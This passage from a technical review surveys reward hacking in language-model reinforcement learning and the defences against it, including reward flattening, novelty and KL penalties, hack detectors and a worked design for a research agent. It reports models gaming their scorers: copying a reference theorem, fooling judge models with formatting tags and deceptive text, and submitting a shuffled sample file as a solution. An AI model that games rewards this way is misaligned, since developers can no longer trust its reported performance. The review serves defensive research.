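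Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a frozen copy of the original model that scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and multiplied the proposer's reward by this score. The new theorems then stayed similar to the originals in length and form. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the target theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is small given that their estimates can vary by about 1.1 points.

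Connecting the practice theorems to the targets mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and the unsolved theorem from the proposer's prompt, the proposer still wrote many difficult, provable theorems, but the solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer worked better than removing both, although the solver soon mastered most of the theorems the frozen proposer wrote.

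The guide is also a learned scorer, so the proposer could learn to exploit its errors. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's instructions during a long trial run, reading the generated theorems and telling the guide to give lower scores to those with the flaws they noticed. The proposer did not get around these instructions during the main run, but a longer run or a stronger proposer might produce flaws that nobody anticipated.

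### Rewarding questions for the direction they move the solver

Training on two equally hard problems can affect the solver very differently. Training a copy of the solver on a group of problems and then testing it measures this effect directly, but takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates the effect from gradients, which describe how the solver's loss, a measure of its error on an example, changes with each of its parameters.

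Let g be the gradient for a correct solution to the proposed problem, and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems that represent what the developer wants the solver to learn. A small training step of size η on the proposed problem lowers the loss on the reference problems by about

η × (g · g_ref)

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

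The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents the proposer from earning a higher reward just by finding problems with large gradients. Suppose the solver has only two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (2, 0) has a cosine of 1, and one with gradient (6, 8) has a cosine of 0.6. Without the division, the second problem would earn three times the reward of the first, although most of its effect is unrelated to the reference problems.

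*CompassPlay* tested this on the programming tasks of Absolute Zero, with 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never had access to as the reference. Average accuracy on programming tests was 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for the difficulty reward. On mathematics it was 50.4%, compared with 47.7%, but this gain is uncertain because the mathematics scores varied so much between the three runs. Training only the solver gave 48.0% on mathematics in a single run, so the difficulty reward did not seem to help there.

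In one theorem-proving experiment, the proposer had access to the source of the reference gradient, which was the proof of a theorem that the solver had already proved. The proposer was supposed to write new theorems based on that one, but it learned to copy it, because a copy has almost the same proof and therefore almost the same gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies. In a separate check, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from the names.

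*CompassPlay* fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much wording the new theorem shares with the original. The share of close copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. With this change, the solver proved as many target theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, and used 40% less computing time. By round 150, however, the totals were close (2,031 theorems compared with 2,010), and each method had only one run. A reward for novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so the gradient term helped.

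The novelty term measures wording, so a proposer could restate an old theorem in different symbols and earn most of the reward. Hiding the reference problems makes copying harder, but the reward's usefulness still depends on how well those problems represent the developer's aim. If all 32 were about geometry, the proposer could earn a high reward for problems that improve performance only in geometry, even if every answer were correct.

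## Which design choices reduce exploitation?

A novelty measure stopped one proposer from copying old theorems, but that fix was specific to one kind of reward. Other methods work with almost any added reward. Most of them protect the reward formula or the scorer that evaluates behaviour, but few protect the choice of questions.

### Flattening high rewards

A learned scorer tends to be least reliable at very high scores, which is where training pushes the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore make very high scores worth little more than high ones. Their reward is

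σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the reward model's score for an answer, r_ref is its score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Suppose the starting model's answer scores 2. An answer that scores 4 earns 0.88, one that scores 7 earns 0.993 and one that scores 12 earns 0.99995. The first two points of improvement add 0.38 to the reward, and the last five add less than 0.01.

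One study trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared several ways of transforming the reward. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The resulting win rate is adjusted for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score limited to one standard deviation from its running average | 0.0% |
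| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference, as above | 70.8% |

The second method also limits the reward, but the limit probably rose with the policy's own scores, and a limit has to stay fixed to be useful.

Flattening changes the reward formula to limit the damage from errors in the scorer. It takes almost no compute, but it leaves the ranking of answers to a prompt unchanged, so an overrated answer still gets a higher reward than a better one. Fu and colleagues found that it mainly kept the model good for longer and did little to improve the best model reached during training. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which they attribute to GRPO having no critic. PPO trains this network to predict future reward, and large rewards destabilise it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify the small differences that flattening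 leaves.

### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Random network distillation rewards an agent for observations that a network predicts badly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn this into a penalty. They train a small network P to predict the reward model's internal features T on ordinary answers, and score each new answer as

r − λ‖P − T‖²

The prediction error is large for unusual answers, where the reward model's score is less reliable. In one example, a long, wrong answer to a laundry problem ranked first among 1,000 answers by reward alone and 996th with the penalty.

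They tested the method on best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The penalty network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. BigBench-Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Test | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
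| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from choosing typical, correctly formatted answers, regardless of the reward model's errors.

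Pessimism protects the scorer from exploitation, but it can also reject a good answer for being unusual, which is a serious drawback in research or creative work. The experiments only selected among answers from a fixed model, but a policy trained against the combined score could learn to write answers that the penalty network gives a low penalty and the reward model scores too highly. The penalty network is also hard to choose, because versions that predicted the features more accurately were no better at detecting bad answers, and often worse.

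### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The KL penalty, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, does not depend on which answers the reward overrates. It limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). *GARDO* (2025) points out that if two answers start out equally likely, the reward alone determines which one the best policy under the penalty will favour. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, a wrong answer that scores 1 point higher than the right one becomes e^(1/β), or about 7.4, times as likely as the right one.

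Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that even the limit on damage can fail if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the starting model gives one kind of worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the scorer awards it 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08. The reward models they measured did not seem to make errors this extreme, but they warn that future rewards might.

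In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient. They reasoned that overrated answers often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy changes the reward a lot. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, with rewards from either a fixed rule or a small judge model that was given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy.

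| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy collapsed under the same judge. The KL penalty prevented that collapse but lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points when the reward was reliable. The gradient penalty did better in every row, but it doesn't protect against an error that covers a broad range of answers.

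The KL penalty can also preserve the starting model's exploits. In a simplified experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it held the policy to the starting model's mix of right answers and exploits, which training would otherwise have improved. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and notes that some large training runs have dropped it.

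For agents that take many steps, penalising changes in individual actions can be ineffective, since one different turn can lead a robot into another room. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead penalises changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This penalty gave better results under the true reward in all of the paper's test environments.

### Constraining or fading a bonus

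When the task reward is sound and only the bonus is suspect, a developer can require that the bonus never cost the agent any task reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, train one policy on the task reward and another on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, α rises and the bonus has less influence. If it earns more, α falls. The bonus can therefore guide the agent but cannot outweigh the task reward for long, which protects against errors in the formula, the scorer and the questions.

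The experiments used 61 Atari games, with random network distillation as the bonus. An agent with the ordinary bonus had a 49% chance of beating one trained on the task reward alone, so on average the bonus didn't help. With the constraint, the chance rose to 65%. The constrained agent also had a 59% chance of beating one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. A schedule assumes that exploration becomes less useful over time, but in Carnival the constrained agent's score jumped late in training while α was falling.

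The method requires training a second policy, and it can compare the two policies only once at least one has earned some task reward. Until then, nothing stops the agent from pursuing the bonus. Results with a different curiosity reward were less consistent.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) goes further in separating bonuses from the task reward. Each bonus trains its own exploratory policy, and the main policy learns from the task reward that these policies find.

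### Freezing or retraining the scorer

A frozen scorer cannot develop a private code with the policy. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another reason to freeze the scorer: a changing reward makes it harder to tell which behaviour earned it. But a frozen scorer's errors also stay fixed, so the policy can learn to exploit them during training.

Gao and colleagues estimated the value of retraining from their formula for over-optimisation. If the policy travels a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

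βd ln k

where β is the over-optimisation coefficient from their formula. Two stages add 0.69βd, and it takes four to double that gain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested up to four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for human judges. Over-optimisation shrank, but for most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also safer, because a policy that had already learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover.

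Even retraining a reward model on known exploits may only lead the policy to find others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted exploits their counselling model had found. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test data (78.6% compared with 78.5%), and the policy learned to exploit it in mostly different ways.

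Retraining without outside information is riskier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and scorer that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. *CoRe* (2026) trains a video generator and its reward model together, using real videos as a reference for both. With a fixed reward model, generated videos scored further and further above real ones, but with retraining the gap stayed near zero. The reward model itself produced these scores, so they do not prove that the videos were good.

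A sensible rule is to retrain the scorer when new labels come from outside the loop, and otherwise to freeze it and stop early. *HarnessRL* (2026) adds a check on updates by requiring separate model calls to propose and accept each change. A rise in reward does not count as support for a change. If a change is meant to remove a false criterion, it must lower the scores of recorded answers that benefited from that criterion.

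### Detecting exploitation

The most direct test measures quality in a way that training doesn't reward. Baldo and colleagues did this for clinical counselling and story writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, its score kept rising, but the counselling score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. By then, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

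One method has a language model read 32 training answers every five steps, look for habits that seem to raise the reward model's score, and write a penalty for each. A smaller model applies the penalties to every answer. With the penalties, the score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The model that wrote the penalties also graded this benchmark, but two other graders also found that the method helped. The method can penalise only habits that have already appeared.

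A held-out measure is weak evidence if it resembles the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge that reasoned before scoring. The trained model also received high scores from a much larger judge, and it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark. Reading the answers, rather than the scores, revealed that the model had learned to produce text that deceives language-model judges in general.

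Developers can't read every episode at scale, so they also use models to read them. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 labelled transcripts. The best were right about 93% of the time, but the share of hacks that the four strongest caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on long episodes of tool use than elsewhere.

Detectors also raise false alarms, and one of the best flagged 2.2% of honest transcripts. If 1% of episodes were hacks and the detector caught 90% of them, it would flag 9 hacks and about 22 honest episodes in every thousand, so a person would still have to check each flagged episode. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) makes checking easier by having the detector identify the exact commands that made up the hack. It argues that the reward alone cannot show whether an episode was a hack, since that depends on how the agent earned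 the reward.

Some developers lower the reward when a detector flags a hack. While training *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a model for machine-learning engineering, developers found it shuffling a sample file and submitting the result as its solution. They had a judge model inspect the code before it ran and gave detected hacks a reward of −0.5. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that such penalties often failed to stop hacking, and that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness during training.

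Developers can also look for exploits before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a separate model to find answers that score highly without being good. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counts how often agents take them. Rates for seven agents ranged from 21% to 76%. Stating a rule about what counted as valid reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38% but made little clear difference to most of the others. These searches can prove that an exploit exists, but they can't rule one out, because a different searcher or more effort might find one.

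### When to stop training

If the held-out measure falls while the reward rises, the developer can stop training and return to the best earlier version. In the counselling experiment, this would have recovered the version that scored 3.69, which is still lower than the score achieved with the penalties. Stopping limits the harm from any of the three parts of a reward, but it also gives up whatever the policy might have learned later.

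Some warning signs don't require a held-out measure. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the flattened reward levels off, since their models were still good at that point. This sign depends on the flattening, because a raw score may keep rising. Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow as their model began to exploit the judge. They caution that this sign could mislead if the exploit lies in a broad, flat region.

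### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to do historical research in a newspaper archive. One assignment is to explain why a town lost its railway. Historians have completed each training assignment and listed their findings. A frozen model compares the agent's report with that list and gives a task reward of up to 1, with deductions for false statements.

Good reports are rare at first, so the developer adds a bonus for answering questions that the agent writes about its assignment, such as how many passengers used the line in its last year. The agent takes notes as it reads, and a separate model tries to answer the questions from those notes.

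| Design choice | Exploit it closes | Exploit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions:** the agent writes twenty before opening the archive. A frozen model removes duplicates, irrelevant questions and any it can answer without the archive. A program secretly draws five. | Writing questions to fit facts already found, or rewording one easy question | Writing twenty relevant but shallow questions |
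| **Answerer:** a frozen model reads only the notes and the passages they cite, and can reply "not given". The answer key comes from the historians' sources. | Developing a code with the answerer, or earning reward for certainty in a wrong answer | Notes that mislead the answerer into the right reply, or mistakes in the key |
| **Payment:** the notes are worth 0.02 for each right answer and −0.02 for each wrong one. The agent receives the change in this value after each step. | Losing and regaining the same answer | Guessing when the odds are better than even |
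| **Cap:** the bonus cannot exceed 0.1 and the notes cannot exceed 1,000 words. | Earning more by adding questions or padding the notes | Filling the 1,000 words with unconnected facts |
| **Final correction:** the program subtracts the remaining value of the notes at the end of every episode. | Keeping the bonus after writing a poor report | Exploiting the task reward |
| **Audit:** people grade reports and read episodes on a fixed schedule. | Exploits that are common and visible to a reader | Rare exploits, or reports that also fool the readers |

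The reward is a form of potential-based shaping, with the value of the notes as the potential. Suppose one agent ends with four right answers and one wrong one, so its notes are worth 0.06, and its report scores 0.60. A second agent asks shallow questions and gets all five right, so its notes are worth 0.10, but its report is slightly worse and scores 0.58. Before the final correction, the second agent has the higher total, 0.68 compared with 0.66. The correction subtracts the value of the notes, which leaves the first agent ahead, 0.60 to 0.58.

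The correction also rules out the usual form of GRPO, which compares the total rewards of whole episodes. PPO can use its critic to credit individual steps, so it can still reinforce finding a useful article before the critic learns that the bonus will be taken back. If the agent also stated its confidence in each answer, a proper scoring rule could replace the fixed 0.02 and remove the incentive to guess.

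Before the main run, the developer should train a copy of the agent on the bonus alone, without the final correction, and examine its behavior. The EAGER experiments did not include this test. If the copy fills its notes with dates and passenger numbers but never looks for the reason the line closed, the question filter needs improvement.

During the main run, historians grade reports on 100 assignments kept out of training. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the audit could miss a small decline. Someone also reads the 50 episodes whose bonuses were largest before the correction, and 50 chosen at random. The random sample has a 92% chance of including an exploit that occurs in 5% of episodes, but only a 39% chance of including one that occurs in 1%.

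The developer sets the stopping rule in advance. If the bonus before correction rises at two audits in a row and the historians' grades do not, the developer stops training and restores the last good version. The final evaluation uses a second set of unseen assignments, because choosing a version by its grades on the first set inflates those grades.

The agent now has little reason to exploit the question bonus, because it has to give all of it back. It can gain more by exploiting errors in the frozen model that grades the reports, since a report that the model overrates keeps its full reward. Only the historians' grades might reveal the error.
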